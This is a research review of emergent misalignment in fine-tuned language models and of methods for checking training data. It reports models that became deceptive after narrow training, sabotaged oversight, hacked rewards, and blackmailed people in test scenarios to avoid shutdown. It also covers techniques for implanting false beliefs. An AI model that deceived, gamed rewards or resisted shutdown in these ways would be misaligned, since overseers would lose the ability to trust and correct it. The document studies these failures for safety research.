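One is that fine-tuning recruits a persona the model already has. Pre-training text comes from many kinds of writers, and someone who gives reckless advice about medicine is probably reckless about money too. A model that represents writers in this way can treat bad examples as evidence about who is writing:

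P(writer | examples) ∝ P(examples | writer) × P(writer)

Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the writer of its training answers is malicious, and a malicious writer is 20 times as likely as any other to leave a security flaw. One flawed answer raises the probability to 17%, and a second raises it to 80%. If the user asked for the flaw, any writer would have supplied it, so the probability stays at 1%. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but the example shows why requesting the flaw for educational purposes could prevent a change in behaviour in unrelated areas, and why the change would otherwise extend to everything a malicious writer might say.

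Another explanation, from a 2026 paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, is that training reaches broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to medicine. If every training example is bad medical advice, training doesn't penalise a model for failing to learn the limit. Zhang and colleagues report that, in Soligo and colleagues' comparison, the broad solution scored better than the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability.

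The third explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the alignment that developers trained into the model, so its earlier behaviour returns, as the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this in their data. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code, though this could also reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

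Erosion of safety training cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and training on wrong advice misaligned it about as much as it did the normal version. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It answered every question with code, so they had to place the questions inside a web application, which makes the exact rates hard to interpret. For example, one answer was a script that displayed "join my cult", which could count as either insecure code or misalignment. Still, base models trained on insecure code gave far more misaligned answers than those trained on secure code.

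Nadaf ran the best test of the persona explanation. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step, so the model could not use that subspace. He also added the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning it.

| Experiment | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed during training | 0.0% |
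| The same, with a random subspace of equal size removed | 27.5% |
| Original model, with the persona subspace added (strongest usable dose) | 45.4% |

These results show that a subspace that existed before the harmful training can cause broad misalignment. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning normally causes misalignment through this subspace. Removing it also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the training domain, where its score fell from 0.90 to zero. The procedure may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, leaving no bad behaviour to spread to other areas. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions, but the model may use those dimensions much less. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace only after training, misalignment fell by about a third, so the trained model can apparently express the behaviour in other ways.

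One of his results doesn't fit the idea that models infer a writer's intent. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. But after 375 steps, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on the insecure version. The educational control that worked clearly in GPT-4o therefore failed in this smaller model, where insecure code had only a weak effect.

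Zhang and colleagues tested whether training could find a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times with different learning rate schedules, but found no version that had learned the advice equally well and was clearly better aligned. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the model fitted its training data more closely. We would expect this if the narrow solution is hard to reach, but the runs may all have arrived at the same solution, and the learning rate schedule is only one of many things the researchers could have changed.

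The persona and easy-solution explanations are compatible. If a model already has a representation of a reckless speaker that works for every subject, strengthening it is an easy way to fit bad examples from any one subject. Nadaf suggests this, and his removal experiment is consistent with it, because with the persona unavailable the model did not find a narrow way to give bad advice either. However, he measured the narrow and broad behaviour with the same alignment ratings, so the two results are not independent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, still describes the cause as an open question.

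### Does honesty change too?

Answers that praise dictators are easy to notice, but for understanding the effects of false training content, it matters more whether the model also becomes less honest about ordinary things.

Herbster and colleagues tested this with MASK, an honesty benchmark. It compares a model's answers when it has a reason to lie with the beliefs it reports when it has none, so honest mistakes do not count as lies. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with the honesty direction extracted from the original model raised the score to between 75% and 79%, depending on the method.

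The ten-point drop is evidence that narrow training on bad advice can make a model more willing to contradict its own beliefs. This evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and the comparison is with the original aligned model, so we can't tell how much honesty would have fallen after training on sound financial advice. Steering raised the fine-tuned model's score well above where it was before fine-tuning, and it raised the original model's score in the same way. This shows that the honesty direction still works after fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning had moved the model along that direction.

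Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found a similar pattern. Training on insecure code rather than secure code increased misaligned results by 23 percentage points on MASK, a test of deception, and 20 points on TruthfulQA, but only 13 points on their general alignment test. TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret than MASK results because a model can give false answers on TruthfulQA without being dishonest. Pletenev and colleagues saw TruthfulQA scores fall after training on ordinary new facts.

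A model can also become less honest without becoming broadly malicious. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments on open models, 15 training runs significantly damaged truthfulness or alignment, but only five damaged both. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems and found no misalignment on their main test, but the model deceived and hallucinated more and was more likely to sabotage oversight. In their steering experiments, adding the "toxic persona" component made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods. Adding a different component, associated with sarcasm and satire, did make it state more falsehoods.

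### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest test, on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds, and had it complete 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model's answer was to "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but to threaten the person with a gun after training on insecure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse after insecure code than after secure code, to exclude damage that fine-tuning does regardless of content.

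Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B. Three others became misaligned with one seed, and seven with neither. Larger models tended to be affected more (the correlation with size was 0.67). Betley and colleagues also saw stronger effects in more capable models. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for GPT-4o.

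In most cases the misalignment appeared late. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly misaligned. On average, this copy had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, this copy came after eight of 40 steps. OpenAI does not provide such copies of GPT-4o during training, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

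These figures may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers used the same test to choose the safe copy and to declare it safe, and a difference can be real without being statistically significant. Betley and colleagues looked at similar training curves for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and doubted that early stopping would help, because the model kept getting better at its task as it became more misaligned. The two groups disagree partly about whether the last few percent of task performance is worth having.

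The late onset of misalignment is also hard to explain with the simplest version of the easy-solution explanation. If the broad solution is easier to reach, we might expect models to learn it first, but these models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. The explanation could still be right if continued training gradually favours the broad solution after the models have mostly learned the narrow task.

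Misalignment is rare after training on insecure code, but when Schreiber and Goldstein trained their models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. This happened after about 39% of the task on average, and no model could keep 90% of its task performance without becoming misaligned. Part of the reason is that the test covers safety and harm, which is close to what the training data taught. Still, the medical result is more relevant than the code result to someone worried about false advice in a dataset.

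All of these rates depend heavily on how researchers measure misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the same answers produce substantially different rates under different judges or thresholds, and that the usual score does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. This may explain why forum answers with many upvotes appeared to cause misalignment in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

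### Do good examples spread as well?

If a few thousand bad answers can change a model's character, good answers might do the same. Anthropic has published evidence on both sides.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's model Claude could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. The researchers trained it on several kinds of good examples.

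| Training data | Misaligned behaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to match Anthropic's principles | 19% |

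The advice data is the clearest case of good behaviour spreading. In those conversations Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma, while in the test Claude faces the dilemma itself and has to act. The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits.

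Training on documents also helped. After base models were trained on texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about AI systems acting well, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, reporting that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which Kutasov and colleagues also found that plain demonstrations of good behaviour did not generalise. They succeeded after comparing many versions of the data, and lost most of the benefit when they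 removed a single rewriting step from the advice pipeline. Developers therefore should not assume that a given set of good examples will generalise, even though some do.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* supports this caution. It describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before its final stages of training. The two kinds of documents led to similar scores on realistic chat and agent tests. Effects did appear on tests close to the documents, but they tended to vanish once the model had been trained to reason. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the improvement survives reinforcement learning, but the two companies used different models, documents and tests, and it isn't clear which of these explains the conflict.

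What a model reads before fine-tuning can also change what it learns from a given set of examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents about the values they were supposed to have, then fine-tuned both on identical data. The models adopted different values. Similarly, in the educational control for insecure code, changing the context changed what the model learned from the same examples.

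Kutasov and colleagues also compared two ways of teaching models the same information about the constitution. One used documents, and the other turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on documents recalled the facts better and hallucinated less about them. The researchers suggest that a model trained on the conversations might learn either that the information is true or that the assistant tends to make things up on that topic. This is close to Goldberg's worry about SFT, applied here to true statements about the model itself. The researchers say they don't fully understand why documents work better. They tested only questions about the constitution, so the result doesn't show whether a habit of fabrication learned this way would spread to other subjects.

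## Does it matter whether the model disbelieves the content or just lacks the knowledge?

In OpenAI's experiments, training on wrong answers about mathematics caused emergent misalignment, even though the answers were not dangerous. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether disbelieving what it learns to say is enough to make a model misaligned. The more strongly their models disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned they became. But other things varied along with disbelief, and nobody seems to have run the matching test on facts that a model simply does not know.

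### Five degrees of wrongness

The researchers chose four harmless subjects: school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had the model write a wrong answer to each question and then rewrite it three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version from 1 (essentially correct) to 10 (nonsense), and they divided the answers into five levels.

One trivia question asks where to go to see the Eiffel Tower. The example answer is Madrid at the lowest level, London at the middle level, and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" at the highest. For a mathematics problem whose answer is 108, the lowest-level solution sets up every step correctly but gives the answer as 110. The highest-level solution misreads the numbers in the problem and contradicts its own working.

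They removed the instructions that had produced the errors and fine-tuned a separate copy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B on each level. They then tested the copies on two sets of unrelated questions, one from Betley and colleagues and one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Among the copies trained on mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers was 4% for the mildest errors and over 60% for the worst. General knowledge scores fell modestly, and only for some of the trivia levels.

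They measured belief by giving the base model multiple-choice questions that listed the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, and recording the probability it gave each option. The less the base model believed a level's answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The correlation was above 0.8 in every subject on Betley and colleagues' questions and above 0.7 on AISI's. With only five levels per subject, any fairly steady rise would give a high correlation, so the agreement between the four subjects is better evidence than the size of the correlations. Misalignment also rose as the answers became more wrong in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B.

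The models' character traits changed too. The researchers asked each fine-tuned model 50 neutral questions and measured how far its activations had moved along eight persona vectors. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others) shifted the most, and they shifted further at higher levels of wrongness. Sycophancy and hallucination, also among the eight traits, shifted less than these three. Greater overconfidence might make a model fabricate more, but the researchers did not test whether these models would admit to not knowing something.

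This work builds on a 2025 study of persona vectors by Chen and colleagues, which used two levels of mistakes. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, that study found that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made a model more "evil". The two studies agree that training on harmless wrong answers can damage a model's character, though evil was not among the three traits that changed most in the newer study. Behavioural tests also show effects on honesty. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that mixing as little as 1% of misaligned examples into an ordinary fine-tuning task led to dishonest behaviour, meaning output that contradicts the model's own beliefs.

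### Measures of belief that disagree

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues examined the fine-tuned models' beliefs in three ways. The models' own written answers to new questions were about as wrong as the training data, but when the models chose from a list, they still preferred the true answer. The researchers also used a truthfulness probe, which estimates from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. The more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe could separate them from the truth.

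The researchers call this disagreement internal inconsistency. Both it and misalignment increased as the data became more wrong, and they suggest that the inconsistency causes the misalignment.

The training data contained only written answers, so the disagreement may simply mean that the models learned to write wrong answers without learning anything about multiple-choice questions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that standard SFT shapes a model's actions rather than its beliefs, and that training a model to lie more often may produce only a simple form of deception. A model that writes "Madrid" and then picks Paris from a list may have a habit tied to one format rather than an inner conflict.

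### One false fact at a time

Few developers would train a model on nonsense about the Eiffel Tower, but many update individual facts. To study this more realistic case, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the base model clearly believed and wrote three datasets about each. They based each dataset on 120 user questions, some of which touched on the fact only indirectly. In the datasets about the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, for example, one user is planning a weekend trip from London to Paris and asks what to sort out before travelling.

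The true dataset gives answers consistent with what happened. For the "instructed-false" dataset, the researchers told the model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won by 52% to 48%, and never to acknowledge that this was false. For the "immersive-false" dataset, they described a world where the false outcome and its consequences had happened, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the trained model saw only questions and answers.

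After training, they used a truthfulness probe to measure how much of the original belief was left:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / (standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts)

A value above zero means that the model still represents the real outcome as truer than the false one, and a value below zero means the reverse.

All the models trained on instructed-false data stated the false fact when asked. Those that retained more belief in the true fact gave more misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on AISI's. If the twelve facts were a random sample, a correlation of 0.77 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.35 to 0.93.

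General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. For the two facts the researchers examined in detail, the referendum and Germany's 2024 cannabis law, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within about one point of the base model's. Instruction-following scores were five to eight points lower than after training on the true version. Compliance with harmful requests was higher after training on the false referendum data than on the true version, but lower after training on the false cannabis data.

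On Betley and colleagues' questions, the immersive-false data caused less misalignment than the instructed-false data for all 12 facts. On AISI's questions, it caused less for 11 facts, and the two versions tied for a fact about mitochondria. The differences were large for textbook facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and close to zero for some news items, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

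Most models trained on immersive-false data ended with surviving belief below zero, so they had largely accepted the false fact. This fits the idea that disbelief causes misalignment. But misalignment rose more slowly with surviving belief in these models than in those trained on instructed-false data. Two models with the same measured belief could therefore differ in misalignment, so something else about the data must matter too.

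### Is disbelief the cause?

The researchers did not control how much belief survived. They measured it after training, together with misalignment, so a third factor could have produced both. Training can make a model say that Remain won either by changing what the model represents as true or by teaching it to say false things while it keeps the old fact. In the second case, the old belief survives and the model may also become dishonest on other subjects. Surviving belief would then show which change took place, without causing the misalignment.

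The experiment with five levels has a different problem, because the answers became more absurd as they became less believable. A model that knows the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has almost as much reason to reject Madrid as the Gulf of Mexico. But someone could name Madrid by mistake, whereas nobody sincerely thinks the tower is in the Gulf of Mexico. Absurd answers may therefore suggest that the assistant is mocking the user or lying.

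This is the persona explanation of emergent misalignment applied to false facts. The version in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) allows for a sarcastic assistant as well as a malicious one. Evidence from the models' internals is compatible with this explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment training strengthened components related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in open models, and weakened components related to the assistant's identity. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for giving wrong advice, the models sometimes took on characters such as "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona" in their reasoning.

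Belief also matters in the persona explanation, because a model has to know the truth to recognise a deliberate falsehood. A developer could separate the two explanations by giving the model an innocent reason for the false answers. The model would still disbelieve the answers, but they would no longer suggest a bad character.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues came close to this test in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They built *Obvious Lies*, a dataset of trivia questions with confident wrong answers, whose questions Villegas-Suarez and colleagues later reused. Every training example included a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) describing a model that gives obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions but is otherwise truthful and helpful. After training on its own wrong answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time with the training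 prompt and never with a new prompt that asked for "right answers" to trivia. When another model had written the training answers, the rate with the training prompt was 21.6%.

Disbelieving the training answers is therefore not enough to make a model misaligned in every context. However, the 11.6% figure suggests that the explanation partly tied the misalignment to the prompt instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues did not measure how strongly the model still believed the true answers. A better test would repeat the 12-fact experiment with the instructions left in the training data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say this kind of remedy has not yet been tested on false facts.

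The instructions may also have influenced the trained models after they were removed. In "subliminal learning," a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the activations of the model that writes the data. When the researchers removed this direction while the model wrote under a system prompt that induced the trait, a second model trained on the data acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the direction without the system prompt, the second model acquired the trait.

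In the 12-fact experiment, the model wrote the instructed-false answers when told to be incorrect and hide it, and the immersive-false answers under a prompt that presented them as true. The trained models could have picked up some of this difference from the text, and a simple classifier based on word counts could tell the two datasets apart 89% of the time. This can't explain all emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues also produced it with reinforcement learning, but it could still explain part of the gap between the two kinds of false data.

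Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used LoRA for all their fine-tuning. This may matter, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to this method. Nobody has repeated the false-fact experiments with full fine-tuning, so we don't know whether the link between belief and misalignment depends on LoRA.

The two experiments also gave opposite results on the truthfulness probe. In the most misaligned models, the probe was worst at separating the trained answers from the truth in the five-level experiment, but best at it in the 12-fact experiment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe both patterns as internal inconsistency, because in each case the probe's results conflict with some other measure. This makes their theory hard to test, since either result would support it.

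Another difficulty is that the model trained on a false fact about Pluto was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. The researchers exclude this model from the 0.96 correlation they report in their comparison of the two datasets. One exception among 12 doesn't refute the theory, but it is further evidence that belief is not the only factor.

A more direct way to test whether belief controls what a model learns is to change the belief and then train the model. Jose and Stastny (2026) did this in *Shallow Beliefs* for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. They first trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find weaknesses. In all their tests, the trained model expressed this view more often than the original model,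 even when challenged.

They then gave it coding problems on which it learned to hack. The model became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents (scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36), even though hacking should no longer have implied bad character if the belief had taken hold. Stating the same idea in the training prompt did prevent the misalignment. The belief was about whether conduct is acceptable rather than whether a statement is true, so the result doesn't directly contradict Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. But a model can pass many tests of belief and still learn from later training as if it did not hold the belief.

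### Subtle and obvious errors

Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, averaged over eight advice topics. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish (one told the user never to see a doctor). If disbelief drives misalignment, they should have caused more of it than the subtle ones.

Their scoring may account for some of this. They treated satirical or absurd answers as incoherent and replaced each incoherent answer with a new one. Models trained on obvious errors gave more of these answers, so the procedure may have hidden some of those models' bad behaviour.

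Even so, the results do not fit a simple rule that more obvious errors cause more misalignment. Both results could be right if the two studies covered different ranges of wrongness. The mildest errors in the five-level experiment were near misses, such as 110 for 108. GPT-4o wrote the subtle errors in Wang and colleagues' data on request, so it probably knew better answers to most of the questions. It may have disbelieved the subtle errors nearly as much as the obvious ones, but the researchers did not measure this.

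Intent could also explain the difference. Someone who wants to mislead a patient would give plausible advice with technical detail, while a cartoonish answer might be a joke. A small slip in mathematics looks innocent, so if apparent intent matters, the mildest errors should cause little misalignment. This explanation fits both sets of results better than disbelief alone, but no experiment has varied plausibility and apparent intent separately.

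### How deeply do models believe what they learn?

Training can leave a model in conflict with itself, depending on how well a new fact replaces the old one. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by testing whether the model applies each fact in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true facts.

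Slocum and colleagues compared three ways to teach a model a false fact: a persuasive prompt, a technique that edits specific weights, and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). In SDF, another model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that take the false fact for granted. Developers then train the model on these documents as they would on pre-training text. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

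Only SDF met all three criteria, and only for some facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. When the researchers told SDF models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, belief in the implanted facts fell only slightly. Longer reasoning also made little difference. The reasoning from a version of Qwen3-32B included the point that 350°F is common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

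SDF worked well for believable falsehoods, such as a story about a golfer turning down a new league, but poorly for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' theory predicts that a model this inconsistent would also become misaligned, but Slocum and colleagues did not test this.

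Their results also raise doubts about using a probe to measure belief. When a prompt presented a false claim as true, standard truthfulness probes usually indicated that the model believed it, but the model often gave the claim up when challenged. The surviving-belief score comes from the same general type of probe, so it may count some shallow beliefs as deep ones.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, provide a second reason for caution. They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any fact placed in a special tag as true. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its activations, and checked whether it would still defend each fact after two rebuttals. The original model had a high count and almost never defended the false facts, while the trained model had a low count and defended them 47% of the time. But within the trained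 model, the count did not predict which facts it would defend (correlation 0.03). After further training with reinforcement learning, the model defended facts with higher counts less often (correlation −0.37). An internal measure can therefore compare models well without reliably ranking individual facts, which matters for the 12-fact result because it depends on differences between facts.

Making a model believe new facts more deeply may also make it more likely to judge invented things to be real. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each on documents about one false fact, and asked them whether things were real or fictional. For invented names such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River", the average probability of "real" rose from 0.8% to 34.3%. Confidence in real things stayed about the same.

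A model that thinks the invented Ondari River exists is probably more likely to make up facts about it, although accepting a false claim is different from making one up. The comparison did not include models trained on documents about a true fact, so the cause could be training on confident documents in general. If the false content is the cause, a developer who uses SDF to avoid internal conflict might end up with a model that more readily accepts invented things.

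### Events after the training cutoff

The 12 facts came from a list of 20. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues left out the other eight, all events after the model's training cutoff, because the base model did not already believe the true outcomes. Their results therefore don't cover teaching a model about recent events, which is the most common reason to update one.

Other researchers have trained models on events after their cutoffs but measured different things. Slocum and colleagues found that false claims about such events were the easiest to implant. Even probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods could not distinguish any of these claims from true statements. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued pre-training six open models on web text from after their cutoffs, then evaluated them with questions about news from before and after, which test knowledge rather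 than conduct.

Sutradhar and Roger came closest to testing for misalignment. Their fact bank contained thousands of false facts, about a quarter of them set after the cutoff. In a scenario where a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, the original Qwen3.6-27B did so in 121 of 240 runs and their trained version in 33 of 240. Training on many false facts evidently doesn't always make a model behave worse. But each document followed a prompt that stated its fact, so the model did not have to contradict its context. The training also included ordinary instructions and a stage of reinforcement learning. We therefore can't tell from this result what the post-cutoff facts did on their own.

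If disbelief causes the problem, fine-tuning on facts a model neither believes nor disbelieves should be safe. But a model often has beliefs about events after its training data ends, because it predicts that things will stay as they were. Slocum and colleagues' base model already tended to favour their false versions of recent news, probably because the true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were surprising. A true update about a surprising event contradicts what that model believes, so it might in principle cause the same problem as a falsehood. The 12-fact experiment could not test this, because its true datasets only repeated what the model already believed.

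Claims that nobody could check have received even less attention. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that training models to deny having preferences could make them dishonest in other ways, as training on insecure code does. This is an argument by analogy, and it assumes the denials misrepresent the model's inner states, which is hard to check.

The table shows what researchers have tested for each type of content. "None known" means no study discussed so far has measured the effect.

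| Training content | Tests for fabrication | Tests for broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Known and true | Becker and colleagues' model often declined to write biographies | No misalignment after training on correct advice (Wang and colleagues) |
| Unknown and true | Becker and colleagues' model almost never declined (most of the unknown claims were presumably true) | None known |
| Unknown and false | None known; Kaplan and colleagues taught invented facts but measured only forgetting | None known |
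| Contradicted and false | Indirect: invented things seemed more real to models trained on one false fact, usually a contradicted one (Sutradhar and Roger) | Misalignment rose with disbelief (Villegas-Suarez and colleagues), though the cause is uncertain |
| Contradicted but true, such as surprising news | None known | None known |
| Uncheckable in principle | None known | None known; only an argument by analogy |

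## How can a dataset be checked before training?

Training on claims a model doesn't know can teach it to fabricate, and training on claims it disbelieves may change its character. A developer can therefore check a dataset for the knowledge its answers require and the traits they may teach. Checking for required knowledge works fairly well, though it is slower than checking for traits, which misses a lot.

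### Testing recall claim by claim

Becker and colleagues tested OASST1 with two models. The base model, which the developer plans to fine-tune, answers questions, and a stronger model (they used GPT-5-mini) does everything else.

1. The stronger model splits each training answer into single claims. It sets aside claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and details already in the prompt (38% of the 64,301 claims in OASST1). Implied knowledge counts too, so an answer that consists of a haiku requires the model to know how many syllables each line has.
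2. For each remaining claim, the stronger model writes five questions that make sense without the original conversation.
3. The base model answers each question twice, after a few solved examples.
4. The stronger model marks each of the ten answers as entailing the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.

A claim counts as known if it meets both of these conditions:

(questions with at least one entailing answer) ≥ 2

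(questions with at least one contradicting answer) ≤ 2

The first condition guards against a question that gives its own answer away. The second allows for vague questions that have several right answers.

One OASST1 prompt asks for the capital of Poland in 1640. The training answer is Warsaw, with the added information that it became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 and that it lay midway between Kraków and Vilnius. These are the results for three of the claims, with Qwen3-4B as the base model:

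| Claim | Entailing answers | Contradicting answers | Unrelated answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw was the capital of Poland in 1640 | 8 | 2 | 0 | Known |
| The Commonwealth's capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596 | 4 | 0 | 6 | Known |
| Warsaw became the Commonwealth's capital in 1596 | 7 | 3 | 0 | Unknown |

The claim about 1640 passes because its eight entailing answers must come from at least four questions, while its two contradicting answers can come from at most two questions. The claim about the move passes with only four entailing answers because they must come from at least two questions. The last claim has seven entailing answers but fails because its three contradicting answers came from three different questions.

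The two claims about 1596 are nearly the same in meaning, so the different results come from the questions. All five questions about the failed claim required both the city and the year. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but three named Lwów, Kraków or Lublin as the city. The questions about the move gave Kraków as the previous capital, which made the city easier to get right.

In a clearer case, a training answer states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. A fact-checker would approve the 85% claim because it is true, but the recall test marks it as unknown to the model.

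Ten identical wrong answers also suggest that the claim is contradicted content rather than unknown. The rule groups both kinds of claim together, but a developer who keeps the base model's answers could separate them. This would be worth doing because the evidence linking false facts to misalignment concerns contradicted content.

### How far to trust the result

By this test, 79.4% of the OASST1 claims that require knowledge count as known for Qwen3-4B. The figure depends heavily on the thresholds. It rises to 84.7% if contradictions don't count, and falls to 62.3% if a single contradicting answer fails a claim. It falls to 53.6% if three questions must each receive two entailing answers. The test is therefore better for comparing datasets under the same rule than for finding the true share of unknown claims.

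The default rule also makes two recognisable kinds of mistake, both of which understate the model's knowledge. Of the 8,199 claims it marked as unknown, 392 had at least six entailing answers, like the one about Warsaw. Another 1,575 had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers entailed them. One of these claims was that a large language model is trained to process and generate human language. Most of the base model's answers described "language models" without the word "large", so GPT-5-mini marked them as unrelated.

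Becker and colleagues paid $43.98 in fees for GPT-5-mini to process 3,468 examples. This included $27.64 for writing the questions and $3.44 for rewriting the answers afterwards, which isn't needed just to check the data. Without rewriting, checking a million examples of similar length would cost about $12,000 at the same rate, and the base model would also have to write over 100 million short answers. Checking a random sample of 300 examples would cost about $3.50 and give a reasonable first estimate. A developer who switches to another base model can reuse the claims and questions but has to collect and judge new answers.

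### A cheaper test based on token probabilities

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, describe a method, UNIT, that asks no questions. The base model reads the training answer, and at each token of a claim the method looks at the most probable alternatives. A separate classifier decides whether each alternative would entail the original wording, contradict it or do neither. The scores are then

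token score = P(entailing alternatives) / P(entailing or contradicting alternatives)

claim uncertainty = 1 − (product of the token scores)

Suppose a training answer says Warsaw became the capital in 1596. Where the year appears, the model assigns 30% to 1596, 10% to 1611 and 60% to words that would continue the sentence with something other than a year. The token score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If all the other tokens in the claim score 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.25. The raw probability of 30% would have made the claim look much more uncertain, but most of that uncertainty was about what to say next, not about the year.

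UNIT marks a claim as uncertain if its score is above the 75th percentile for the dataset, so it always marks about a quarter of the claims, whether the model knows nearly all of them or hardly any. It can rank claims within a dataset but cannot measure how much of the dataset the model doesn't know.

Becker and colleagues criticise the method for being sensitive to how a claim is phrased and where it appears, and for ignoring implied knowledge such as the form of a haiku. But the sensitivity to position has an advantage, because during fine-tuning the model also sees the earlier part of the answer, which may help it recall what follows. UNIT accounts for that help, unlike a set of separate questions.

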